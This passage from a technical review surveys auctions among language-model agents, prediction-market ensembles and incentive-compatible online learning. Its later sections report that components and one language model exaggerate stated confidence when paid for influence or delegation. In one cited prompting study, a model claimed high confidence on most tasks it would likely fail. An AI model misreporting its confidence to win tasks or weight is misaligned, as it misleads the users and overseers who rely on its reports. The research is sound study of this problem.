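| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
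| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The six models were almost equally able, but their confidence varied widely. Only the two Claude models' forecasts were more accurate than predicting the average success rate every time, and all six models underestimated their token use.

In the simulated auction, a model bids the lowest payment it would accept for a successful fix, and it loses $2 if it fails. It wins if its bid is below a random limit between $0 and $1. Ignoring token costs, the break-even bid for a model with probability p of success is 2(1 − p)/p dollars. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both succeeded 80.6% of the time, so both would break even at $0.48. But using each model's average stated chance of success instead, the break-even bid is $0.15 for Gemini and $1.16 for GPT-5.2, which is above any possible limit. Their shares of auctions won therefore reflect confidence much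 more than ability. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 for a bidder that knew in advance which bugs it could fix.

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for real work on 50 bugs. The market fixed 29, and GPT-5.2 alone fixed 24. In a second run, the market fixed only 23, while a central router (a single language model call that assigned each bug) fixed 27 with the same six workers. The market probably beat GPT-5.2 in the first run because it used six different models, not because they bid. The market's own results differed by six bugs between runs, so differences of this size may be chance. When the models saw a summary of their own past success and overconfidence before bidding, the market fixed 28. All six models date from before May 2026, and newer ones may judge their own abilities more accurately.

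*Markets, not planners*, a DeepMind paper by Liu and colleagues, describes agents that win tasks in auctions and may subcontract parts of them. This design avoids part of the problem because the agents estimate only their own costs, while a single central model estimates the value of the work.

### Training a network to bid

The DeepMind system trains the small network beside each language model to estimate what a state is worth and how far below that value to bid, rather than asking the language model for a bid. With mirror descent, the best-performing method, the system adjusts the fraction of the estimated value that it bids, multiplying it by a number slightly below 1 after each win and slightly above 1 after each loss.

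The main test in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* is the News Market, a set of research questions about 1,000 invented corporate and scientific controversies. The answers require facts from four separate collections of documents. Two agents compete to search each collection, one with narrow queries and one with broad queries, and a sales agent writes the final answer. The paper compares this market of agents with a central controller, a single model that decides at each step which collection to search or whether to answer.

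| Method | Success | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller, same model as the market | 48.4% | 3.23 | 0.035 cents |
| Central controller, stronger model | 78.8% | 4.37 | 1.060 cents |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 3.12 | 0.102 cents |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 1.85 | 0.053 cents |

With mirror descent, the market performed almost as well as the stronger model at about a tenth of the cost. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, it did worse than the controller built on the same model. PPO compared each profit with the average of earlier profits. As competition grew, even successful bids earned less than that average, so PPO penalized them and lowered the bids further. The market's success thus depends heavily on how its bidders learn, which the equilibrium theorem does not address.

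The market had an advantage in this comparison because its bidding networks had already learned from earlier questions when the measurement was made, while the controllers had only written instructions.

The market also has a central component, a language model called the assessor. Before each auction, it reads the question and the facts collected so far and rates every agent's usefulness from 0 to 10. It is instructed to rate the sales agent 0 or 1 while facts are missing, and to give high scores to the agents that can find them. Each bidding network computes its bid only from its agent's score and whether the agent already owns the state. Much of the routing therefore happens before anyone bids. The experiment shows that prices can turn central ratings into good sequences of actions, but not that the agents could coordinate without those ratings.

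The assessor is also expensive. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs, the market scored 85.0% and the controller on the same model scored 84.8%. The market's agents cost 0.019 cents per task, compared with 0.042 cents for the controller, but the assessor raised the market's total to 0.344 cents, about eight times the controller's cost.

In a third test, on difficult mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection, the auction determined how much work went into each problem. Some agents wrote solutions, others checked them, and others revised them. A "submitter" bid to hand in the current answer, and work stopped when it won. The answer was therefore revised again only if some agent outbid the submitter.

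| Method | Accuracy | Revisions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 69.17% | 0 |
| One revision for every problem | 70.54% | 1 |
| Two revisions for every problem | 71.80% | 2 |
| Central model decides when to revise | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction beat the central model by a statistically significant 2.2 percentage points, but here too the auction had a trained value estimator and an assessor, while the central model followed a prompt. The bids in this test were trained with PPO, which failed in the News Market, so PPO does not fail on every task.

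### Leaving the bids to selection

*Economy of Minds*, published in June 2026, gives each new agent a fixed bid instead of a learned one. The bid is slightly above the highest competing bid at the first auction the agent can enter, so the agent is sure to win once. Payments follow the bucket brigade. Agents also pay a periodic rent, and the system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions (exploration) and makes mutated copies of the richest (exploitation).

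In the designers' tests, fixed bids worked better than bids written by the language model, one constant bid for all agents, or Holland's rule of bidding in proportion to wealth. They connect this result with Baum's finding that adjustable bids can lead to speculative bubbles. They also prove that the highest surviving bid for a recurring situation ends up no higher than the value of the best agent for that situation, and falls short of that value by at most the largest premium a newcomer can add. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents close to the best keep arriving.

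*Economy of Minds* reports that on MATH, a collection of competition problems, agents limited to short outputs and narrow roles improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average was 43.9%, which is 8 points below the 51.9% scored by a complete agent that used the same Llama 3.1 model without these limits. The complete agent's score was previously published and does not come from a new run under the same conditions. Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* also gives the 57% figure and describes the societies of agents as small, with 10 to 17 members.

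The average was better than the complete agent's on a financial research test, where each agent could use only one of four tools. The designers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Finance test | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent with all four tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
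| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the average score by 4.5 points, which is less than one question on a test of 20 questions worth 5 points each. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from replacing and rewriting the agents' prompts. But we can't tell from these figures how much the backward payments contribute, because exploration and exploitation both depend on the wealth those payments distribute.

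## How accurate are market ensembles as classifiers and regressors?

In the best-known experiments on simulated markets, researchers kept the trees of a random forest but replaced the equal-weight average of their predictions with a market price. The market usually made fewer errors than the forest, but on most data sets the gain was well under one percentage point.

### Betting functions and the price equation

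In the market that Barbu and Lay designed, each trader m has a budget β_m and a betting function φ_m. For a case with features x, this function gives the share of the budget that the trader would spend on each class k if the prices were c. Their experiments use three types, where h_k is the trader's own probability for class k:

- A constant trader spends a fixed fraction of its budget in proportion to h_k, whatever the prices are.
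- A linear trader spends the share (1 − c_k)h_k, so it buys less of an expensive class.
- An aggressive trader spends the share h_k if the price is no higher than h_k, and nothing once the price is more than 0.01 above it.

The prices have to keep the total amount of money constant whichever class turns out to be right. If B is the total amount bet, this requires

Σ_m β_m φ_m,k(x, c) = c_k B

for every class k. The left side is the money spent on class k. Dividing it by the price c_k gives the number of contracts sold, each of which pays 1 if k is correct, so the payout always equals B. After each training example, every trader loses what it spent and collects 1 for each contract it holds on the correct class.

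With constant betting, the price is the weighted average described earlier. Barbu and Lay prove that training such a market, with steps scaled by the amount bet, is stochastic gradient ascent on the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log prices of the correct classes. The procedure adjusts the square roots of the budgets, so no budget becomes negative, and keeps the budgets summing to 1. The result holds only approximately for the other betting functions. The market can overfit the training labels, and in the main benchmark Barbu and Lay chose the number of passes through the data by cross-validation.

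### Specialised traders

The strongest idea is to make each leaf of a decision tree a trader. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and a leaf is an end point that holds the training examples with the same answers. Each leaf bets only on the cases that reach it, using the class proportions among its own training examples as its probabilities. In a forest of 50 trees, every case reaches 50 leaves, one per tree. If all the budgets are equal, the price is the ordinary forest's prediction. During training, each case moves money only among the leaves it reaches. This gives each leaf its own weight, so a tree can influence the price strongly in some cases and weakly in others.

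Even a trader with a poor record can be useful where no one else bets. Barbu and Lay show this with points that are positive inside a triangle and negative outside it. Each side of the triangle divides the plane in two, and each of the six half-planes has its own trader. The three traders on the outer half-planes always predict "negative" and are always right, so they become rich. The other three always predict "positive" and are often wrong, but they are the only ones that bet inside the triangle, so the market predicts "positive" there. The market classified all 2,000 test points correctly.

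### Classification results

Barbu and Lay first generated 5,000 two-class problems, each with 100 features and 200 examples. They varied the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, from 1% to 50%. The trained markets made significantly fewer errors than the random forest when the Bayes error was at most about 30%, and about as many on harder problems.

They then used 31 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning problems. In each run, the forest and the markets used the same 50 trees and differed only in how they combined them. The constant and aggressive markets each did significantly better than the forest on 22 data sets, the linear market did so on 19, and none did significantly worse on any. The table gives error rates for some of these data sets.

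| Data set | Random forest | Constant market | Aggressive market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 16.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Cylinder bands | 22.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Isolet (spoken letters) | 17.0% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Car | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Connect-4 | 19.6% | 19.3% | 19.5% |
| Abalone | 45.5% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| Letter recognition | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Across all 31, the constant market produced consistent but small gains, lowering the error rate by a mean of 0.5 percentage points and a median of 0.2.

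Barbu and Lay also compared the market with implicit online learning, which picks new weights that fit the latest example without moving far from the old weights. Both methods averaged the same leaves and differed only in how they updated the weights. The market was significantly better on nine data sets and never significantly worse. On Madelon, an artificial data set with 500 features, its error was 25.6% after one pass, against 26.5% for implicit online learning. With up to ten passes, the errors were 21.6% and 26.4%. Implicit online learning barely improved with more passes, and Barbu and Lay report only one step-size schedule for it, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

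The market reweighted the parts of a classifier built by AdaBoost, a standard boosting method, to find lymph nodes in 54 CT scans. At three false alarms per scan, the detection rate rose from 79.6% to 81.2%, which meant finding about nine more of the 569 nodes.

### Regression results

*The Artificial Regression Market* (Lay and Barbu, 2018; first version 2012) extends the design to numerical predictions. Traders bet on a continuous range of values, so the price becomes a probability density. A "reward kernel" determines how much a bet earns for being close to the correct value. One version pays only for the density placed on the exact value, and the other also pays for nearby values, according to a bell curve. The final prediction is the average of the leaves' predictions, weighted by budget.

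On 23 data sets, the exact-value version had a significantly lower squared error than a random forest on 12 and a higher one on 3. The bell-curve version was better on 11 and worse on 2. On the Boston house price data set, both versions reduced the squared error from 10.47 to 10.13.

The market helped more when the trees were limited to a depth of five questions, which also roughly halved prediction time. On one synthetic problem, the bell-curve market reduced the shallow forest's squared error from 29,344 to 21,183, close to the 19,432 of a forest with full-depth trees. Shallow trees have more bad leaves, so weighting leaves individually helps them more.

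These figures overstate the market's accuracy. Lay and Barbu trained the market for 50 passes and reported the pass with the lowest error on the test data, but they did not select the forest's result this way.

### Changing the traders' utility

Storkey and colleagues used 20 whole trees as traders and gave them isoelastic utilities with randomly drawn levels of risk aversion, all higher than a Kelly bettor's. They compared this market with a random forest made of the same trees by the log-likelihood of the test data, which rewards good probabilities as well as correct classes.

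The market of trees did better on all seven UCI data sets. On letter recognition, its log-likelihood was higher by 190 over roughly 1,070 test cases, or about 0.18 per case. On sonar, the difference was only 1.1 over about 70 cases. A similar market of neural networks beat the market of trees on three of the seven data sets.

On letter recognition, changing the utility function improved the result more than transferring wealth did. On the smaller multiclass data sets, adapting wealth made no significant difference to accuracy. It mattered more when some of the classifiers were much worse than the rest. The baseline forest's probabilities were a plain average. Storkey and colleagues did not test recalibrating those probabilities, which is a simpler way to correct underconfident averages.

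### Comparisons with newer methods

These experiments date from 2011 and 2012. Gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost have since become a standard choice for tabular data, and later test results are less favourable to markets.

*Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets* (Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues, 2021) describes a market in which each trader is assigned one training example and buys only contracts on that example's class. The trader buys if the new case lies inside an ellipsoid around its example, and the ellipsoid changes size with the price. An evolutionary procedure keeps the most profitable traders and mutates them. On a heart disease data set, the market classified 52 of 60 test patients correctly, compared with 58 for a random forest. The forest was more accurate on five of six random splits of the data. Both methods scored 99.81% on a task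 of matching inventors in patent records.

Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*, tested the same kind of market with 441 combinations of settings. The market's best accuracy on the heart disease data was 66%, while they cite earlier papers in which random forests and XGBoost reached just under 90%. The gap is large, although the comparison is indirect because the figures come from separate experiments. In May 2026 several of the same researchers wrote in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* that artificial markets were not yet a robust alternative to conventional supervised learning.

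Performance also depended heavily on the LMSR's liquidity. On the simple task of separating one species of iris from two others, raising the liquidity from 5 to 300 raised accuracy from 67% to 94%. Always choosing the larger group gives 67%, and standard methods reach about 100%. Lower liquidity worked better for predicting whether studies replicate, so the designer has to tune it for each problem.

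### Questions on which no trader bets

The replication task is to predict whether a published finding will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (2021) introduced a market for this task in which the traders are programs. They use 41 features of a paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. If a paper is too unlike the training examples, no trader buys anything and the market makes no prediction.

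The reported accuracy covers only some of the papers. According to Chakravorti and colleagues, the original market was right 89.4% of the time, but it answered for only about a third of the test papers. If a coin toss decided the rest, overall accuracy would be about 63%. When they tested the same design on the same 192 findings, the best setting answered for 36% of them with 79% accuracy. Other settings answered for about as many but were only 57% or 58% accurate. For comparison, *Replication Markets* (2020) reports that markets of human researchers gave a prediction for all 104 replications and were right on 73% of them.

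A trader bets only if it has a training example nearby, but that example may not predict the right answer. In the heart disease test by Chakravorti and colleagues, traders bet on almost every patient, yet a third of the answers were wrong.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a later version, trained on 402 replications and tested on 30 new ones. The designers rejected settings that produced almost no trading, and this time the market made a prediction for every study. It predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. Prices barely distinguished the two groups, averaging 0.67 for the studies that replicated and 0.66 for those that didn't. When human researchers traded alongside the programs, the market's mean absolute error fell from 0.47 to 0.45, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 0.5 on every study, but the number of correct predictions also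 fell, from 17 to 16.

### Pricing training examples

A market can also select the data on which a model trains. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (Jha, Leplat and Phan, 2025) treats each training example as a contract in an LMSR market. The "traders" are measures of an example's usefulness, such as how uncertain the model is about it and how unusual it is. The method standardises these measures within each topic and adds them with fixed weights to get the number of shares q_i. The example's price is exp(q_i/β) divided by the sum of these terms across examples, where β is the liquidity parameter. The method divides this price by the example's length raised to a power γ, then takes the highest-scoring examples until it has used up its budget of text.

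On AG News, a collection of news articles to be sorted into four subjects, the market did slightly better than selection by a single measure.

| Share of data kept | Market | Market with balanced classes | Highest-loss examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| 25% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained models solved 2.5% with the market's selection and 2.0% with selection by uncertainty alone. Both standard deviations over three runs were at least one percentage point, so the difference means little. According to the abstract, the market also reduces variance, but the standard deviation of its loss was 0.016, compared with 0.007 for selection by uncertainty.

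The market adds very little to a weighted sum here. No trader has wealth, no outcome settles the contracts, and the price is simply a softmax, the standard function that turns scores into positive numbers summing to 1. It preserves the order of the scores. Taking logarithms shows that, within a topic, the method ranks examples by

q_i − βγ log(length_i)

which is a weighted sum with a penalty for length. The liquidity parameter only changes the size of the penalty, and a designer could get the same ranking by changing γ. Across topics, the prices also control how much each topic contributes, which simple quotas could do as well. Jha and colleagues criticise existing methods for relying on ad hoc weighted sums, but their results include no test of a plain weighted sum of the same measures. The improvement on AG News may therefore come entirely from combining several measures.

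### Gains from the market form

Barbu and Lay's experiments suggest that prices had little to do with the markets' gains. Constant traders ignore the price, while aggressive traders respond to it strongly, yet the two markets had the same error rate to one decimal place on 29 of the 31 UCI data sets. In a separate test on one of the 31, a set of satellite images, the aggressive market overfitted more. The trained markets extended the forest by giving each leaf its own weight. Friedman and Popescu had already used learned weights to combine such leaves in 2008, without a market, but Barbu and Lay did not test that method.

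The comparison with implicit online learning is some evidence that the budget update helps, since both methods used the same leaves and averaging formula. But the update doesn't require a market, as Soft-Bayes shows. The isoelastic markets are stronger evidence for a gain from the market form, because their traders' responses to the price pool the probabilities differently. If all traders have the same risk aversion, this pool is a known statistical formula, the α-mixture. Mixing traders with different levels of risk aversion goes beyond that formula. On the one data set for which Storkey and colleagues show the comparison, the mixed market did about as well as the best single level, without having to search for that level.

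When the whole market abstains on a case, that case isn't counted, which raises the market's accuracy. Any classifier that gives probabilities can do the same by skipping its least certain predictions. A fair test would let a random forest skip as many papers as the market does and compare their accuracy on the rest. Chakravorti and colleagues ran no other classifier on the replication data, so their 79% accuracy doesn't show that a market is better at selecting which papers to classify.

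## When does a component gain influence by misreporting?

The trees and classifiers in most of those experiments were fixed, so they could not misreport. A component optimized to gain weight may misreport even under a proper loss, because the learner uses a further formula to convert losses into weights, and that formula can give the component more weight for an exaggerated report than for an honest one.

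### Exaggeration under Hedge

Take Hedge with squared loss and a component that reports a probability r for some event. Before rescaling, Hedge multiplies the component's weight by exp(−η(1 − r)²) if the event occurs and by exp(−ηr²) if it doesn't. A component that believes the probability is q therefore expects the factor

q exp(−η(1 − r)²) + (1 − q) exp(−ηr²)

To find the report with the highest expected weight, set the derivative with respect to r to zero:

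q(1 − r) exp(−η(1 − r)²) = (1 − q) r exp(−ηr²)

Since r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1, this rearranges to

r/(1 − r) = q/(1 − q) × exp(η(2r − 1))

The left side is the odds of the report, and q/(1 − q) is the odds of the belief. The exponential is above 1 when r is above 1/2 and below 1 when r is below 1/2, so the best report is farther from 1/2 than the belief. With a learning rate of 1, a component that believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.81.

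| Report | Expected loss | Weight factor if the event occurs | Weight factor if not | Expected weight factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.914 | 0.613 | 0.824 |
| 0.81 | 0.222 | 0.965 | 0.519 | 0.831 |

The exaggerated report has a higher expected loss but still gets more weight, because the exponential flattens out as losses grow. Raising a loss from 0 to 0.5 removes 0.39 of the weight, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes only another 0.24. A component therefore gains weight on average by making its losses more uneven. Extreme reports do this because their loss is tiny when they are right and large when they are wrong.

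When the learning rate η is small, the exponential is almost a straight line, and the distortion is roughly η q(1 − q)(2q − 1). With the usual learning rate for 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, about 0.015, a component that believes 0.7 does best by reporting 0.701. The distortion is much larger at η = 3, where even a component that believes 0.5 does best by reporting about 0.07 or 0.93.

### All or nothing in a Kelly market

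Wealth in a Kelly market follows the Hedge formula with log loss and a learning rate of 1, and there the distortion is extreme. Suppose the market places Kelly bets for a trader according to its reported probability r, and the trader is too small to affect the price m. Each unit of its wealth becomes r/m if the event occurs and (1 − r)/(1 − m) if it doesn't, so a trader with belief q expects

q r/m + (1 − q)(1 − r)/(1 − m)

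The expected return per unit of wealth is linear in the report r, with slope (q − m)/(m(1 − m)), where q is the trader's belief and m is the price. A trader that maximises expected wealth should report 1 whenever its belief is above the price and 0 whenever it is below. With a belief of 0.7 and a price of 0.8, an honest report turns each unit of wealth into 1.06 on average, while a report of 0 turns it into 1.50. The market then receives a report that the event almost certainly won't happen, even though the trader considers it likely.

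If the trader maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth instead, the price only adds a constant and leaves

q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r)

This is the expected logarithmic score, which an honest report maximises. The same market can therefore reward either honest or all-or-nothing reports, depending on which quantity a component's training increases.

A trader that can move the price has less reason to exaggerate, because a larger bet gets worse odds. Suppose its belief is 0.7 and the other traders' wealth-weighted average is 0.6. Its best report is 1 if it holds a tenth of the total wealth, 0.86 if it holds a fifth, and about 0.70 if it holds half.

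### Selfish experts

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* studies misreporting in learners that multiply an expert's weight by f(p, outcome) after each round, where p is the expert's report. Each expert chooses p to maximise its expected weight. Since f scores the forecast, the update is incentive compatible exactly when f is a proper scoring rule. Honesty is then also best for experts that collude to maximise their combined weight, because the expected total is the sum of the individual expectations.

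One standard update, which multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, passes this test because it is linear in the loss. An expert therefore maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss, and with squared loss it does that by reporting its true belief. Hedge's exponential update is nearly the same when η is small, but it fails the test because it is not linear in the loss.

With absolute loss, |p − outcome|, the straight-line update also fails, because an expert does best by reporting 0 or 1, whichever is nearer its belief. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give the example of two experts with beliefs of 0.49 and 1. They report 0 and 1, which gives the learner a tie even though their beliefs average 0.745. This matters in practice because FiveThirtyEight's pollster ratings relied mainly on absolute loss at the time.

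Experts that report 0 or 1 when they are less certain can double the learner's worst-case loss relative to the best expert's. Suppose a deterministic learner must answer 0 or 1 in each round and follows the weighted majority. One expert always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the learner's answer. After T rounds the learner has lost T, and one of the experts has been wrong at most T/2 times. But that expert may have been certain when it was right and close to 0.5 in its belief when it was wrong, so that each error added only about 1/2 to its true loss. Its true loss can then be as low as about T/4, a quarter of the learner's. With honest experts, the learner's loss would approach twice the best expert's at worst.

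A truthful update avoids this particular trap but leads to another. A strictly proper rule must pay an expert that believes 1/2 more for reporting 1/2 than for reporting 0 or 1. An expert that always reports 1/2 therefore gains weight relative to one that makes extreme reports and is right half the time, although both have the same absolute loss. An adversary can exploit this gap. For the quadratic rule, Roughgarden and Schrijvers' construction works as follows over 9,000 rounds:

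1. For 8,000 rounds, expert A reports 1/2, B reports 0 and C reports 1. The outcome is always the opposite of the learner's answer. The learner loses 8,000 and each expert loses 4,000, but A ends up with the most weight.
2. For the last 1,000 rounds, A is certain and wrong, B is certain and right, and C reports 1/2. The learner follows A and loses another 1,000, while B loses nothing.

The learner's total loss is 9,000 and B's is 4,000, a ratio of 2.25. A similar construction works against every strictly proper rule, although the ratio varies. The table gives the worst-case ratio of the learner's loss to the best expert's true loss over many rounds. A randomised learner may choose its answer by chance.

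| Absolute loss | Deterministic learner | Randomised learner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest experts, standard update | 2 | 1 |
| Selfish experts, best truthful update found | 3.41 | 2.62 |
| Selfish experts, lower limit for any truthful update | above 2 | above 1 |

If a ratio stays above 1, regret per round never shrinks to zero. Under mild conditions, the same limits apply to updates that are not truthful, so the designer can't avoid them by allowing misreports and correcting for them.

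These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data may be much better. Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten experts that switched at random between well-informed and badly informed periods. After 10,000 rounds, the loss under each of three truthful updates was about 1.02 times the best expert's. Under the standard update, with experts that rounded their beliefs to 0 or 1, the loss levelled off at between 1.15 and 1.2 times the best expert's.

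### Shares and later rounds

An expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so Freeman and colleagues assume that experts maximise that share. Under this assumption, even the straight-line update with squared loss no longer makes truthful reporting optimal. In their example, one expert believes 0.5 and all the others report 0. If the event occurs, the others lose much of their weight, so any weight the first expert keeps gives it a larger share than the same weight would if the event did not occur. The expert therefore gains by reporting a probability slightly above its belief. With three experts and a learning rate of 0.3, its best report is about 0.52.

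It is harder still to keep experts honest when they care about later rounds. Freeman and colleagues designed an update under which honesty is best for an expert's share in the next round, but not always in the round after. Under their update, a given advantage in accuracy shifts the most weight when two experts have equal shares. An expert that has an equal share now and expects to beat its rival next round therefore does best to keep the shares close to equal this round. It can do so by moving its report towards the rival's, since similar reports earn similar losses. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the rival reports 0.3, and the expert is sure that next round it will be entirely right and the rival entirely wrong. If it believes this round's event has a probability of 0.7, its best report is about 0.68. The gain from misreporting is tiny, and to find it the expert has to predict its rival's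 future accuracy as well as the event.

The distortion is much greater when a single prize depends on the final ranking. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes three forecasters of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob beats her if the event occurs and Charlie does if it doesn't. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting competition on the website Kaggle admitted to skewing predictions.

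### Approximate truthfulness

With a high learning rate, Hedge resembles this contest because it gives nearly all the weight to the leader. Frongillo and colleagues prove that with a low learning rate and squared loss, experts have almost no incentive to misreport, even if they value being chosen in any combination of future rounds. If the learning rate η is below 1/4, every report more than 4η from an expert's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives the expert a better chance of being chosen whatever its rivals report.

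The proof fixes everything except one expert's report and the outcome in a single round. Let a₁ be the amount by which a slightly better score would raise the expert's share if the event occurs, and a₀ the amount if it doesn't. The best report then satisfies

r/(1 − r) = q/(1 − q) × a₁/a₀

The earlier condition for Hedge has the same form, with exp(η(2r − 1)) as the ratio. One outcome can change each expert's total score by at most 1, so under Hedge the ratio a₁/a₀ lies between exp(−3η) and exp(3η). Changing the odds by a factor in this range moves a probability by at most about 0.75η, well inside the stated limit. The argument holds for every possible sequence of other outcomes, and therefore for their average, so it also covers forward-looking experts.

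The result extends to other follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) algorithms whose regularizers bound this ratio. The proof does not cover online gradient descent, which can reduce an expert's weight to zero. A slightly better score may then leave that weight unchanged.

To keep regret low over T rounds, the designer sets the learning rate η in proportion to 1/√T, so the distortion also shrinks as 1/√T. Over all T rounds, the misreports add a loss of order √T, the same order as Hedge's ordinary regret. With N experts, Hedge's regret against the best expert's true beliefs is at most 2√(10 T ln N). With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, sensible reports stay within 0.019 of the experts' beliefs, and the regret bound is about 960, compared with 303 for honest experts. With a million rounds, reports stay within 0.002.

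The lower bounds in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* concern absolute loss, so they don't contradict this result. The theorem assumes that experts have fixed beliefs, treat the events as independent and take their rivals' reports as given. It doesn't cover an expert that could change how its rivals report later, although Frongillo and colleagues expect the result to extend to that case. Experts may also waste effort looking for the small remaining gains from misreporting. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give a rule that eliminates those gains but has a larger regret bound.

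### Choosing several experts at once

Many systems choose a group of experts, such as the top eight entrants in a competition. A designer could treat every possible group as a single expert, but there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 experts from 100. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) instead uses follow the perturbed leader, a close relative of FTRL that adds random noise to each expert's total loss and chooses the m experts with the lowest results.

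Whether the mechanism is approximately truthful depends on the noise distribution. An expert's chance of joining the group is the probability that the noise carries it past the cut-off. The density of Laplace noise falls exponentially on both sides of zero, so a small shift in the cut-off changes the density there by a bounded factor, wherever the expert stands. This factor plays the same role as a₁/a₀. The density of Gaussian noise falls ever faster in the tails, so the factor grows without bound as an expert falls further behind the cut-off, and the guarantee fails.

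If the designer scales standard Laplace noise by s, an expert's best report lies within 2/(s − 2) of their belief. Sadeghi and Fazel set s to √(T / ln(K/m)) when choosing m of K experts over T rounds. For 5 of 100 experts over 10,000 rounds, the limit on misreporting is 0.036. But their experiment covered only the 284 games of one American football season. The limit is then 0.26, which would allow a forecaster with a belief of 0.6 to report 0.86. They also modelled misreporting by adding random errors up to this limit instead of calculating each forecaster's best report. The low regret in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of how strategic forecasters would affect the learner.

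The second algorithm also handles groups whose members have overlapping strengths, where a second similar expert adds little. It uses a separate copy of a truthful single-expert learner to choose each member of the group. Honesty is then exactly optimal for an expert that cares only about the next round, but when the members' contributions add up, the regret bound is larger than the first algorithm's by a factor of roughly √m for a group of m experts.

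### Which parts of a trained system behave this way?

The selfish-expert model applies to components driven by influence as their payoff. Training each component on its own squared or log loss doesn't give it an incentive to misreport to gain influence, even if the learner later weights the components by their accuracy, because the weights never feed back into training. Training all the components on the loss of the combined forecast doesn't create this incentive either. A component may then learn to report something other than its best estimate, but only because this improves the combined forecast.

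Training a component on its profit, its wealth or how often the learner selects it fits the model, and so does copying the richest components and deleting the poorest. With copying and deletion, the timing of the selection determines which behaviour spreads. Suppose components bet on separate series of events, and each event has a true probability of 0.7 and a price of 0.6. Half of the components report honestly and place Kelly bets, and the other half report a probability of 1 and stake everything. After five rounds, 17% of the gamblers still have money, and each of them has 12.9 times its starting wealth. No honest component can have more than 2.2 times its starting wealth. A designer who copied the richest 5% at this point would copy only gamblers. After 50 rounds, a gambler has about a 1 in 56 million chance of having any money left, while a typical honest component has nearly tripled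 its wealth.

The bid shading in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* is direct evidence that trained components exploit a payment rule. The second-price runs don't show whether training would produce honest bids, because the designers imposed honest bidding.

The closest evidence on stated confidence comes from a prompting experiment. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model that it would earn a fee whenever a simulated user delegated a task to it, whether or not it succeeded. They also gave the model its true chance of success on each task, so any misreport had to come from the incentive. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

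Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with and without the fee on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. With the fee, the amount by which average confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.096 to 0.192, and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. An aggregator could correct a uniform exaggeration by scaling every report down, but it can't recover a distinction that is missing from the reports. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the misreporting in the first experiment would eliminate 68% of the user's potential gains from delegation, and that 71% of this loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model misreports.

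The model in this experiment read about the fee in its prompt and was not rewarded in training for being chosen. The fee also differs from a market, where a participant loses wealth by making a confident mistake. Here, the only penalty for a failure was that the user became less trusting.

Overconfidence alone is not evidence that a component is seeking influence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that language models became more confident as they discussed a question, by 10.5 points when the group ended up wrong and by 5.5 when it was right. Strategic behavior isn't needed to explain this increase. Such a bias can still gain a component influence, as it did in Fradkin and Krishnan's simulated auction. To show that an incentive caused the exaggeration, an experiment has to compare reports made with and without the incentive, as *The Confidence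 Game* did.

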